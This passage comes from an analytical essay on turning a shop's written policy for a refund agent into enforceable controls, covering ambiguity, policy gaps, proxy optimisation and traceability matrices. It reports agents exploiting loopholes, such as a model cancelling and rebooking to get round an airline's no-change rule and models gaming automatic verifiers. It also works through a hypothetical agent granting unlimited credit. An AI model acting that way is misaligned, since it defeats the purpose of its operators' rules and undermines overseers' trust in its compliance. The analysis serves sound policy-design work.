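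The insurance error came from PolicyGuard's model-written checklist, which listed facts in the policy, such as the price of insurance, as things the agent must tell the customer. Five of the checklist's 48 items were stricter than the policy.

PolicyGuard did better when the checking model could also see the original policy. GPT 5.4 blocked 60.1% of attempted changes when it had only the checklist and was told to block if any item was unmet. It blocked 44.1% when it had the full policy as the authority and the checklist as advice. The agent's success at tasks that required a change rose from 28.8% to 44.2%, and PolicyGuard missed no violations in either version. The policy text and the blocking rule changed together, so this test can't separate their effects.

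A control can also return the ambiguity to a person. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a service that checks a chatbot's answers against rules in formal logic and scores how faithfully those rules represent the source document. Several language models independently translate the user's question and the chatbot's answer into logic. If too few of the translations are equivalent, the service returns TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, with up to two competing interpretations and scenarios that show how they differ. AWS ranks this result as more severe than a finding that the answer contradicts the rules.

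The organisation sets the threshold for agreement between the models. At 0.9, the service reports more ambiguity but makes fewer wrong translations than at 0.5. AWS recommends improving the variable descriptions before lowering the threshold. If a variable for length of service is described only as "How long the employee has worked", the models may not convert two years into 24 months. For R6, a variable that records whether the customer asked would need a description of what counts as asking, and whoever wrote that description would be choosing how to read the requirement. The models can also all produce the same wrong translation.

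Habib and colleagues tested whether their system's translations depended on how a policy was phrased. They took 40 sentences from each of three documents and had a model paraphrase them without changing who may do what. A second model rejected ten of the 120 paraphrases. With one model doing the translation, exact matches with the correct permissions fell sharply:

| Document | Original wording | Paraphrase | Fall when scored by meaning |
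|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 58.3% | 8.3% | 19.4 points |
| Conference management | 89.5% | 47.4% | 18.4 points |
| Course registration | 58.3% | 22.2% | 13.9 points |

About half of the fall came from the scoring, which marked "submit" as wrong if the original sentence had "send". Scoring by meaning fixed this, and the smallest of the remaining falls could be due to chance. The full system, which uses several models and further checks, was tested on only one document, where its score by meaning fell from 50.0% to 42.1%. The test covered only 38 sentences, so the true fall could be anywhere from zero to about 20 points.

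This test complements the one with human reviewers. If reviewers agree that two sentences mean the same thing but the system turns them into different permissions, the translation is at fault. If they disagree about what the original sentence means, the policy needs to be clarified first. The shop could try this on R2 with little effort by rewording it as "A supervisor must approve any refund of more than $200" and comparing the two translations.

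### Precise rules and broad standards

One remedy is to make every requirement precise. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. Code can check a rule, and people can predict the result, but a rule may fail to match its purpose. R4 allows one refund per order, presumably so that nobody gets paid twice for the same goods. A customer who returns a faulty kettle on Monday and a faulty toaster from the same order on Friday would get only one refund, though the shop owes two.

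A standard such as "refund what the customer is fairly owed" would handle the kettle and the toaster correctly, but somebody has to judge what is fair in every case. Capable models may disagree on that, given the kappa of 0.42 among Zhang and colleagues' judges.

OpenAI has recently moved some way towards standards. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026), it reorganises the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI reasons that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds a section on using conversations, memories and other context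 to work out what people intend. It keeps a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases people did not anticipate, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own. Under the Model Spec, the model should raise considerations the person may have missed and leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz thinks the new version is similar to the old one in practice. The red lines have not changed, the five values often conflict, and many of the new examples are too obvious to teach much about hard cases. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revision, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters.

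Standards are easiest to justify when a capable model reads them to decide what to do. But a control has to work when the model's judgement fails, so the shop could keep R6 as a standard in the prompt and have code enforce a narrower rule. For example, the code could block compensation payments until the customer clicks a "request compensation" button. This would not stop the agent from offering compensation in the chat. PolicyGuard has a similar gap because it checks tool calls but not promises the agent makes to the customer.

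### Two readings of R6

R6 forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer asks. Suppose a customer whose kettle arrived broken writes "What will you do about this?", and the agent offers a $20 credit on top of the refund. On a strict reading, the customer has to ask specifically for compensation, such as money or a voucher, while on a lenient reading, an open question about how the shop will put things right is enough.

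| Customer's message | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd like a $20 credit for the delay." | Asked | Asked |
| "What will you do about this?" | Not asked | Asked |
| "This is the second broken kettle you've sent me." | Not asked | Not asked |
| "I don't want compensation, just the kettle I ordered." | Not asked | Not asked |

A check for the exact word "compensation" would match neither reading. It would block the credit in the first row and allow one in the last row.

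The shop records both readings beside R6 but keeps it as a single entry, so the list still has ten requirements. If the ten disputed offers in the earlier example all followed messages like the one in the second row, the strict reading gives 25 violations of R6 and the lenient one gives 15. Until the shop chooses a reading, it should report any coverage figure that depends on R6 as a range.

An engineer who has to build something in the meantime can consider which mistake would do more harm. An unwanted $20 credit would do little, so the lenient reading may be good enough for R6. The strict reading is safer for R5, where a mistake could give a stranger somebody's home address. The manager responsible for R6 could probably decide which reading is right quickly by looking at the four messages, but would probably say R6 was clear if asked only that.

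## What a written policy leaves out

Suppose the shop settles on one reading of every requirement and builds a working control for all ten. An engineer then gives the agent a tool for issuing store credit, which nobody considered when writing the policy. Only R6 affects the tool, since credit can be a form of compensation, but R6 applies only when the customer hasn't asked, and it sets no limit on the amount. If the shop judges the agent by customer satisfaction, the agent can raise its score by granting huge credits to everyone who asks. This would defeat the purpose of at least three requirements without violating any.

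| Requirement | Probable purpose | What unlimited credit allows |
|---|---|---|
| R2 Approval above $200 | A second person looks at large payouts | $5,000 in credit with no supervisor involved |
| R3 30-day limit | Old orders stop costing the shop money | Credit for the full price a year after delivery |
| R4 One refund per order | Nobody gets paid twice for the same goods | A refund and a credit for the same kettle |

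### Why contracts have gaps

Economists and legal scholars have studied the same problem in contracts for decades. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that work to reward functions, the numerical scores designers give AI systems to maximise. A complete contract would state what each party owes in every possible situation, and in practice nobody can write one. People fail to think of some situations. They could foresee others, but drafting a term for each would cost more than it is worth. A term is also useless if it depends on a fact that no court could verify. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate or let a court decide.

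Even a simple contract can have gaps. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify the peas' condition, but the buyer doesn't mean to pay for rotten ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are likewise routine and largely unavoidable. A company's policy for its agent probably has gaps for the same reasons.

When people make agreements with each other, law and custom fill many of these gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give an example from earlier AI safety research, in which somebody hires a worker to carry boxes across a room and pays her per box. A vase later appears in her way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows that if she broke it, she could lose money or her job and would feel ashamed. In effect, the contract has an implied term about vases. A robot rewarded only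 for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the robot, unlike the worker, cannot predict which actions the community would judge wrongful, and it has nothing like shame or the fear of punishment to make such a judgement affect its choices. They don't recommend programming in a fixed list of norms, because norms depend on context. For example, people wouldn't care about the vase if the boxes held equipment that trauma patients urgently needed.

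Language models have since learned a lot about human norms from text, and a current model could probably guess that a shop doesn't want to give away unlimited credit. But a model can understand what somebody wants without acting on it. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many of some object as possible while complying with a user, who then asked for "some". Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. When the researchers asked it separately what the user wanted, it correctly answered "more than one" every time. Other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, generally gave more than one. All the models tested are now old, and the researchers deliberately gave them conflicting goals, so the result is weak evidence of how often a current agent would do this.

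A control written in code can't fill gaps in the written policy. A human cashier who knew R2 would probably hesitate before issuing $5,000 in credit, but the code for R2 receives only refund calls, so it wouldn't check the credit.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

One response is to build agents that don't take their instructions as a full statement of what people want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a stated reward function as evidence about the one its designer intended, and only for the situations the designer had in mind.

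"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps that contain only dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. Because her maps had no lava, a reward function that penalised it would have produced the same behaviour in her tests as one that ignored it. The robot therefore can't infer anything about lava just because Alice left it out.

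The method expresses this as a probability:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*·φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the reward function Alice wrote, w\* is the one she intended, and M̃ is the environment she had in mind. The robot follows a route ξ with features φ(ξ), such as the amount of grass crossed. The expectation is the value, judged by w\*, of the routes that w̃ would produce in M̃. Alice is therefore more likely to write a reward function that works well in M̃, and a larger β means she is assumed to be better at choosing one. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer from w̃ a range of plausible intended reward functions, then picks a route that does well under the worst of them.

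Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this on small simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Even without a sensor labelled "lava", their robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the reward literally. Both robots did worse when they relied on a classifier that could identify only the three familiar terrains.

The cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Asking the designer would be better. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the system chose informative questions that asked the designer to compare reward functions. This approach substantially outperformed the original method in new environments.

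The shop can apply the same reasoning to its policy without the mathematics. When the managers wrote the policy, the agent couldn't issue credit, so it would have behaved the same with or without a credit limit. The lack of a limit therefore isn't evidence that the managers would permit unlimited credit. It would help to record beside the policy which tools the agent had when they wrote it, and to ask them again what they would permit whenever it gets a new tool.

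### Underspecified models

In machine learning, "underspecification" has a technical meaning that is easy to confuse with gaps in a policy. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. These models can behave very differently from one another when people use them in other settings.

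The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the pixelated images. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease likewise differed more on images from a camera type absent from the training data.

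An underspecified policy, by contrast, leaves some decisions open. The two problems can occur separately or together. Where the shop's policy doesn't cover a decision, the outcome depends on the model's default behavior, which tests based on the policy won't check. The shop could switch to a model that passes all the same tests and find that the typical credit has risen from $10 to $500.

Much of the later research uses the name "multiplicity", and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reviews that work. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) summarises studies in which models that differed only in their seed had nearly equal accuracy but disagreed on individual predictions. To study this in language models, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues added 45 training runs to an existing set of small models in *PolyPythias* (2025).

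The effect varies in strength. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models grew more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule in one experiment on harmful behaviour, and the results did not change meaningfully. Random seeds may therefore matter less for the large models that companies use. However, switching to another developer's model changes far more than just the seed.

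### Optimising only some of what people want

An omission does more damage if the agent has a reason to exploit it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. The world has L attributes that people care about, and people's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, represents limited resources. Once the agent reaches the limit, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value, b.

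The designer gives the agent a proxy, an objective that depends on only J of the L attributes. The agent then increases the proxy as far as the constraint allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase the proxy.

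Reaching the floor isn't necessarily a disaster. The paper's second theorem gives the condition under which it can be: for every level of utility u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, then however low u is, optimising any proxy that increases with its attributes eventually brings utility down to u or lower, provided that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The condition is also necessary for this guarantee.

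Diminishing returns are the main way to satisfy this condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as its marginal utility divided by its marginal resource cost. The condition holds if, as each attribute grows, its sensitivity never rises and eventually approaches zero, if utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and if marginal costs stay above some positive minimum.

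An invented example with two attributes, customer satisfaction x and the shop's money m, meets these conditions. Negative money is debt. Let

U = 10 − 2^(−x) − 2^(−m), with x + m ≤ 6.

The shop starts with x = 0 and m = 6, and the agent maximises satisfaction alone.

| Satisfaction | Money | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8.98 |
| 3 | 3 | 9.75 |
| 6 | 0 | 8.98 |
| 8 | −2 | 6.00 |
| 12 | −6 | −54.00 |

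At first the agent helps, because the shop has plenty of money and unhappy customers. Utility peaks when the two attributes are equal and then falls, although satisfaction keeps rising. If the shop cannot borrow, the agent must stop at the third row, and the shop is no worse off than when it started. If the shop can borrow 6, the agent continues to the last row. A manager who checked only during the first half of x's rise to 6 would conclude that the proxy was working.

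Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies and a combination of them. One is to stop the agent from changing any omitted attribute, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, the agent could then do nothing, because raising satisfaction always costs money. They acknowledge that it is also hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is for a person to intervene regularly, either replacing the proxy or switching the agent off. This guarantees nothing if the agent might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. If the agent is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as improving the proxy requires, the person can choose the J most sensitive attributes as the proxy, and small steps are guaranteed to help. In the example, satisfaction starts out 64 times as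 sensitive as money. The two become equally sensitive at x = 3, where the person should stop the agent.

The combined version does better still, with the world converging to the best feasible state. At each step, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent leaves everything else unchanged. The proof requires concave utility and a convex constraint. Choosing attributes by sensitivity also requires a person to compare all of them, including the omitted ones, so the method works better for goals that are known but hard to specify than for goals nobody has thought of.

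### From objectives to hard constraints

A requirement isn't an objective that the agent pursues. An agent that ignored every customer would satisfy most of the shop's requirements. Enforcing R3 more strictly gives an agent no reason to grant credit; any pressure to do so comes from whatever else it pursues, such as customer satisfaction. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that enforcing an incomplete policy makes anything worse.

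Some hard constraints fit directly into the model. If the shop didn't allow its money to fall below 2, the floor on money would rise to 2, and the agent would stop at x = 4, with a utility of 9.69. But each constraint protects only the attribute it names, and the theorem requires only one omitted attribute with a low enough floor.

Most of the shop's requirements have a different form. R2 prescribes a procedure for one kind of payment, so it closes one way of spending money on satisfaction and leaves others open. The theorem doesn't cover such rules, because they can give the set of feasible states a different shape from the one it assumes. The mechanism still seems plausible, since an agent under pressure to please customers may find whichever route remains. But the theorem also assumes an agent that pursues its proxy without limit. A language model answering one customer may stop much earlier,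 and its training may have given it other values. I would therefore use the theorem only as a reason to look for open routes, not to predict how much credit the agent will grant.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest leaving omitted attributes alone, which is itself a hard constraint. The nearest equivalent in software is to block every tool that the policy doesn't cover. The agent then couldn't issue store credit until the managers had written a requirement for it. The refusal would reveal the gap in the policy, but this approach would also block some acceptable actions. It doesn't help with unforeseen uses of a tool that the policy does cover, such as refunding more than the customer paid.

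The shop could also reduce the pressure on the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an economic argument for paying teachers a fixed salary. Teachers paid by test scores may neglect skills that the tests don't measure. By the same argument, the shop might do better to give satisfaction scores less weight.

### Agents that follow the rule and defeat its purpose

Anthropic observed this behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, under an airline policy that prohibits changes to basic economy flights. According to the passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the model found ways to give customers what they wanted while keeping to the letter of the policy. In one, it cancelled and rebooked, which it did not count as a modification. In another, it relied on the rules for cabin upgrades. Anthropic thought the behaviour came from empathy for customers in difficulty. Mowshowitz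 asks whom the model is supposed to be aligned with, since the customer and the airline want different things.

In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) audited the τ²-Bench policies and found the same two loopholes. The airline policy doesn't state whether an agent may upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change the flight, and Cao argues that a competent agent could defend either answer. The benchmark's maintainers have since permitted this workaround in one task and refused it in another, without changing the policy. It is debatable whether Claude defeated the rule's purpose, because nobody had written that purpose down.

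Cao also audited the benchmark's retail policy and found two gaps, but no agent could exploit them. For example, the policy doesn't state whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it, but the software moves a modified order out of the "pending" status and then rejects further changes. A control can cover an omission by accident in this way. If an engineer later removed that check as unnecessary, the gap would become exploitable, and no requirement on the list would reveal it.

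Omissions can also harm customers. In a test from *PolicyBank*, a customer's office chair arrives broken, and they want to exchange it for the same model. The retail policy allows exchanges only for a different product option, so a control that enforced it exactly would refuse a request that the test's designers wanted the agent to accept.

Training can create this behaviour too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that learned through reinforcement learning to satisfy an automatic checker while avoiding the reasoning the task was meant to require. This is closer to the situation in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because training pushes the model towards a proxy. None of these studies shows how often agents exploit gaps in real companies' policies.

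### Looking for omissions

If the shop enforced all ten requirements, it could truthfully report 100% coverage whether or not it limited store credit. Coverage is measured only against the written requirements, so it gives no information about what the policy omits.

A reviewer can find some omissions by reading the policy. Besides hazard analysis, they can use Cao's four questions to check whether a clause covers a given scenario, deals with edge cases, combines clearly with other clauses and relies on unstated assumptions. Cao found all 17 gaps in the two policies this way, with AI assistance, before looking at any agent's behaviour. Only five also turned up in the agents' failed runs. Deciding what counts as a gap took judgement, so another reviewer might have produced a different list.

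In an incident review, the reviewer identifies which requirement, if any, the agent violated in each complaint or unexpected loss. If it violated one, a control failed or was missing. If it violated none and the managers still object to the outcome, the policy probably has an omission. A customer who receives $5,000 in credit is unlikely to complain, so the shop should also check totals that no requirement limits, such as the credit granted each week and the largest amount per customer.

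Open-ended testing can find an omission before it causes a loss. A tester gets a goal, such as leaving the chat with as much of the shop's money as possible, rather than a particular requirement to break. The tester can be a person or another model, and the test should run on a copy of the shop's systems with every tool available. The managers then review the outcomes, including those in which the agent broke no rule.

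Consistent behaviour across repeated tests isn't evidence that the policy is complete. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave language models programming tasks whose descriptions were missing details. On one set of short Python problems, the ten programs a model wrote for each task all behaved identically in 50.3% to 73.0% of tasks, depending on the model and the test set. Ten identical credits of $50 could likewise reflect the model's habit rather than a rule in the policy.

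Neither method can show how many omissions remain. Incident review misses harm that nobody notices, and open-ended testing depends on what testers think to try. If a tester obtains $900 in credit for a year-old order, the shop should record a credit limit as a proposed requirement and disable the credit tool until the managers decide on the limit.

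## Linking each requirement to the control that should enforce it

The shop believes that controls enforce some of the requirements on its list. To check this, somebody has to write down which control is meant to enforce which requirement. Software engineers call this requirements traceability. *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) defines it as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards and backwards, from its origins to the finished system and any later changes.

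Gotel and Finkelstein spent a year studying traceability with more than 100 practitioners. They distinguish a requirement's history before it enters the specification from its history afterwards. For R2, the earlier history is the finance department's wish for a second person to look at large payouts, and the later history is the code that checks for an approval. Most tools dealt with the later history, but most of the problems that practitioners blamed on poor traceability came from the earlier one. For example, a note of why finance wanted the limit would help the shop decide whether a $5,000 credit from the store-credit tool needs approval, while a link from R2 to its code would not.

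### Links in both directions

Standards for safety-critical software require these links. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, Jama Software's *live traceability for airborne systems development* says developers must document the links from system requirements to high-level software requirements, from those to low-level requirements, and from low-level requirements to source code and test cases. AFuzion's *DO-178 & DO-254 Traceability* adds that the links must also run backwards, partly so that engineers can find code that serves no purpose. Both companies sell products or services for this work, but NASA asks for similar links in its own projects.

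NASA's *SWE-052*, a handbook entry on two-way traceability, explains what tracing in each direction can reveal. A design element with no matching code means a function is missing or incomplete. Code with no parent element is an "orphan", and the team has to discuss whether the system needs it and, if it does, add the missing requirement.

In an agent's policy, forward links reveal requirements that have no control, and backward links reveal rules that have no stated reason. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports an example of a requirement with no control. The airline and retail policies in τ²-Bench both require the agent to make only one tool call at a time, but none of the paper's formal rules covers this. Without enforcement, agents made several calls at once in 34.5% of the airline turns that used tools. With enforcement, they did so in 34.0%. The retail figures were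 20.6% and 20.4%. The rates barely changed because nothing was checking for this violation. The benchmark doesn't score it either, so the violations would not have been visible from the benchmark scores alone.

### The refund agent's matrix

Engineers usually record the links in a table called a traceability matrix. The shop's matrix has a row for each requirement, plus one for a rule that an engineer found while reading the code.

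| Requirement | Linked control |
|---|---|
| R1 Verified owner | C1 compares the verified customer with the order's owner |
| R2 Approval above $200 | C2 looks for a supervisor's approval |
| R3 30-day limit | C3 compares the delivery date with today's date |
| R4 One refund per order | C4 looks for an earlier refund on the order |
| R5 Personal data | C5 searches outgoing text for other customers' data |
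| R6 No unprompted compensation | None |
| R7 Reasons for refusals | None |
| R8 Courtesy | None |
| None | C6 rejects refunds to gift cards |

R1 to R5 have links, so the apparent coverage is 5 of 8, or 62.5%. The prompt mentions R6 and R8, but they have no links because a prompt isn't a control. A single link for R5 could hide a channel that C5 doesn't cover, so the shop should give R5a, R5b and R5c separate rows and leave each one empty until somebody has found the code that covers it.

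C6 is an orphan. It may block refunds that the policy permits, or it may enforce something that nobody wrote down. Deleting it without asking would be risky, because a rule can accidentally cover an omission. If, for example, the finance department remembers that refunds to gift cards used to fail and that the payment company has since fixed the fault, the engineer can remove C6.

NASA recommends giving each requirement a unique identifier, listing it only once, and making one person responsible for the matrix. A requirement can need several controls, and a control can serve several requirements. A spreadsheet is enough for a small project, but someone has to update it by hand when the policy or the code changes.

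### Checking the links clause by clause

A matrix entry can be wrong from the start, especially if a language model wrote the rule. Appendix H of *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes a translation process with four checks:

1. A model splits the policy into numbered atomic requirements, and every formal rule it writes must carry the number of the requirement it came from. The process then looks for requirements without rules and rules without requirements. This finds omissions, but a badly wrong rule passes if it has a valid number.
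2. A model receives each rule without the sentence it came from and describes in plain language what the rule does. The process compares that description with the original requirement. If C3 counted 30 days from the order date, for example, the description would mention the order date, and a manager who can't read code could spot the mistake. Withholding the original sentence makes it less likely that the model will read the intended meaning into an ambiguous rule.
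3. The process compares the rules' assumptions about data with recorded runs of the agent. If a rule looks for a field that the tool never sends, it will never match anything, and no error will appear.
4. A model acting as judge reads the written policy and the conversation at each point where the rules would permit or block an action. The developers revise the rules until they agree with the judge or decide that the judge made a mistake.

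The researchers ran the whole process five times on the airline policy, using recordings from ten tasks. Every translated version ended in full agreement with the judge. They then tested each version in 15 trials, five on each of three new tasks. The hand-written rules succeeded in all 15 trials, as did two of the translated versions. The other three succeeded in 14, 13 and 10.

In seven of the eight failed trials, the translated rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. The main cause was the insurance error described earlier, in which the rules required a covered reason from every customer. The recordings used to check the rules contained only three attempts to cancel, and the judge labelled all three as violations, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched all three labels. The judge and the translator were also the same model, so they could share a misreading. Recordings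 for this kind of check should include at least one permitted and one forbidden action for each requirement, and a person should label some of them.

AWS offers a commercial version of clause-level mapping. Its service for checking a chatbot's answers produces a fidelity report, which splits the source document into numbered statements and shows which rules each statement supports. According to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyRuleReport*, the report can include each rule's supporting statements, an explanation of how they justify the rule, and an accuracy score from 0 to 1 with an explanation of the score. AWS intends the report for subject experts who don't read formal logic.

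The whole policy gets two scores, also from 0 to 1. Coverage measures how much of the document the rules represent, and accuracy measures how faithfully they represent it. If the shop's only rule were a perfect version of R2, accuracy would be high but coverage low. Coverage would be high and accuracy lower if every requirement had a rule but several rules contained the wrong number.

AWS explains only what a higher score means, so a coverage score of 0.9 can't be converted into a number of missing requirements. The statements can also include background facts, which changes the denominator. Reading the statements that have no rule would be more useful to the shop than either score. Both scores compare rules with a document, so they can't show whether a running system applies the rules.

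### Recovering links that nobody recorded

Many organisations have both a policy and controls but never recorded which control should enforce each requirement. A language model can read the code and propose these links. Two measures of its accuracy are recall, the share of true links it finds, and precision, the share of its proposed links that are true.

*Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods of linking requirements to code files on three software projects where the true links are known. In such test sets, often only 1% to 5% of possible requirement-file pairs are true links. The older method first retrieves the files whose wording most resembles the requirement, then asks a model about each file separately. One requirement, about tourists leaving feedback on a site,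 links to six files, but existing methods of this kind find only two because the other four use different vocabulary.

Banerjee and colleagues therefore gave a model the whole codebase at once. In another version, one model argued for links and another argued against them. Each responded to the other's list, and a third model decided.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve similar files first | 42.3% | 43.6% |
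| One model reads all the code | 80.9% | 17.8% |
| Two models debate and a third decides | 71.0% | 24.5% |

The model that read all the code found about twice as many true links as the older method, but more than four out of five of its proposals were wrong. This was partly because it was prompted to prefer false links to missed ones, which makes sense if a person will check every proposal. Debate reduced the number of proposals to check by about 30% on two of the projects and by half on the third, where recall also fell by 19.3 points.

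For measuring enforcement, a false link is worse than a missed one. If the model misses the link between R3 and C3, the shop wastes an hour looking for a control that exists, but if it wrongly links R7 to code that formats chat messages, the shop believes it has a control that it lacks. Accepting the model's links unchecked would create silent gaps while raising the apparent coverage. A model is therefore useful for suggesting where to look, but a link should count only after somebody has read the code. A shop with a handful of short checks would probably get better results from a model than these large projects did, though it would also need the help less.

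*Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) found different results when linking documentation to code. Precision was high for all the language models, while recall ranged from 47% to 75%. Documentation often refers to particular pieces of code, which may have made false links easier to avoid. The models tested, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, are now old. Some of their errors were "phantom" links to code that the documentation mentioned but the provided files didn't contain. In a policy matrix, a phantom link would credit a requirement with a control that may not exist. A simple program can catch these links by checking that every linked file and function exists.

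### The medical-records policy

The same links can support very different claims. For example, Hong and colleagues generated 88 requirements for a medical-records agent and judged that code could enforce 34 of them. They built checks for 23 of those 34. The benchmark's software already enforced one more, and the remaining ten needed medical knowledge that the researchers did not have, such as the right dosage units for different drugs.

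| Requirements counted | Number | Share with a newly built check |
|---|---|---|
| The whole policy | 88 | 26% |
| Within the agent's scope | 57 | 40% |
| Enforceable by code | 34 | 68% |

Hong and colleagues counted an action as a violation only if one of the 23 checks would reject it, so the violation rate with those checks running was 0% "by construction". That rate doesn't measure compliance with the other 65 requirements.

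In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) described Hong and colleagues' work as covering 23 of 88 rules and tried to cover more of the policy automatically. A language model wrote rules in Cedar, a policy language from AWS. A program checked them for errors and contradictions, and another model compared them with the written policy. Mondl and colleagues then replayed the recorded runs by passing each recorded action to the new rules, without running the agent again.

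| Recorded runs | Violated one of the 23 requirements | Blocked by the new rules | Runs with a write that the new rules blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, general web tools | 39.0% | 30.3% | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary, dedicated tools | 23.0% | 57.7% | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary, with the 23 checks | 0.0% | 55.7% | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial, general web tools | 78.0% | 72.0% | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial, dedicated tools | 62.0% | 82.0% | 33 of 33 |
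| Adversarial, with the 23 checks | 0.0% | 85.7% | 32 of 32 |

The last column casts doubt on Mondl and colleagues' interpretation of the 55.7% and 85.7% as violations of the rest of the policy. The new rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs that contained a write (an action that adds something to a patient's record, such as a medication order), even on ordinary tasks, which aren't designed to provoke violations. A rule that banned all writes would do about as well on this measure. Hong and colleagues also report that the agent completed 67% of the ordinary tasks with the 23 checks running. Since the new rules blocked 167 of those 300 runs, they must have blocked at least 67 in which the agent completed its task.

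That doesn't prove over-blocking, because an agent can complete a task and break the policy on the way. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, both require confirmation before a write. They rely on the same record of whether the agent restated the patient's identity and the user then confirmed. The agents may have skipped this step in almost every run, but the results would look the same if the software had failed to recognise confirmations. A matrix would list these as two linked requirements, although a single fault could break both.

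Some of the rules are stricter than the policy. The policy requires the agent to confirm that a duplicate entry is intended, but the corresponding rule, which fired 89 times, forbids all duplicates. The policy also requires the agent to retrieve only what it needs. Mondl and colleagues turned this into a limit of 50 results per query, a number they chose themselves, and that rule fired 139 times. Both rules are tagged with the correct policy clause, so a check that only looked for missing links would not flag them.

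Mondl and colleagues tagged each rule as coming from either the written policy or the code of Hong and colleagues' server. They included the server's rules to make the comparison fair, but those rules account for about a third of all firings, so the block rates measure more than enforcement of the written policy.

The new rules may not cover everything that the 23 checks did. On ordinary tasks with general web tools, 117 runs violated one of the 23 requirements, but the new rules blocked only 91 runs, so at least 26 violating runs got through. This may be partly because many of the new rules apply only to the dedicated tools. Part of the difference may also arise because Hong and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if the agent couldn't supply the information that a check needed.

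In their comparison, Mondl and colleagues don't report how many of the 88 requirements their own rules cover. Comments in their rule files describe the policy as having 56 bullets and name rules for only 17 numbered clauses. Some of the blocked actions probably broke requirements that Hong and colleagues hadn't covered, but the block rates can't show how many. Somebody would have to read a sample of the blocked actions and decide whether the written policy forbade each one. It would also take little effort to replay the runs without the two confirmation rules and see how far the block rate falls.

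### Links that go out of date

A correct link can become wrong without anyone touching the matrix. Banerjee and colleagues note that developers often postpone or skip updating links, so the records in industrial projects are frequently incomplete or outdated. In the refund example, at least three kinds of change could cause this:

- **The policy changes.** The managers shorten R3's limit to 14 days, but C3 still allows 30.
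- **A tool changes.** The refund tool used to give amounts in cents, so C2 asks for approval above 20,000. After an update the tool gives amounts in dollars, and a $5,000 refund passes without approval.
- **The model changes.** C1 to C4 read business records, so a new model makes no difference to them. But a control that looks for certain phrases in the agent's messages may stop working if the new model words things differently.

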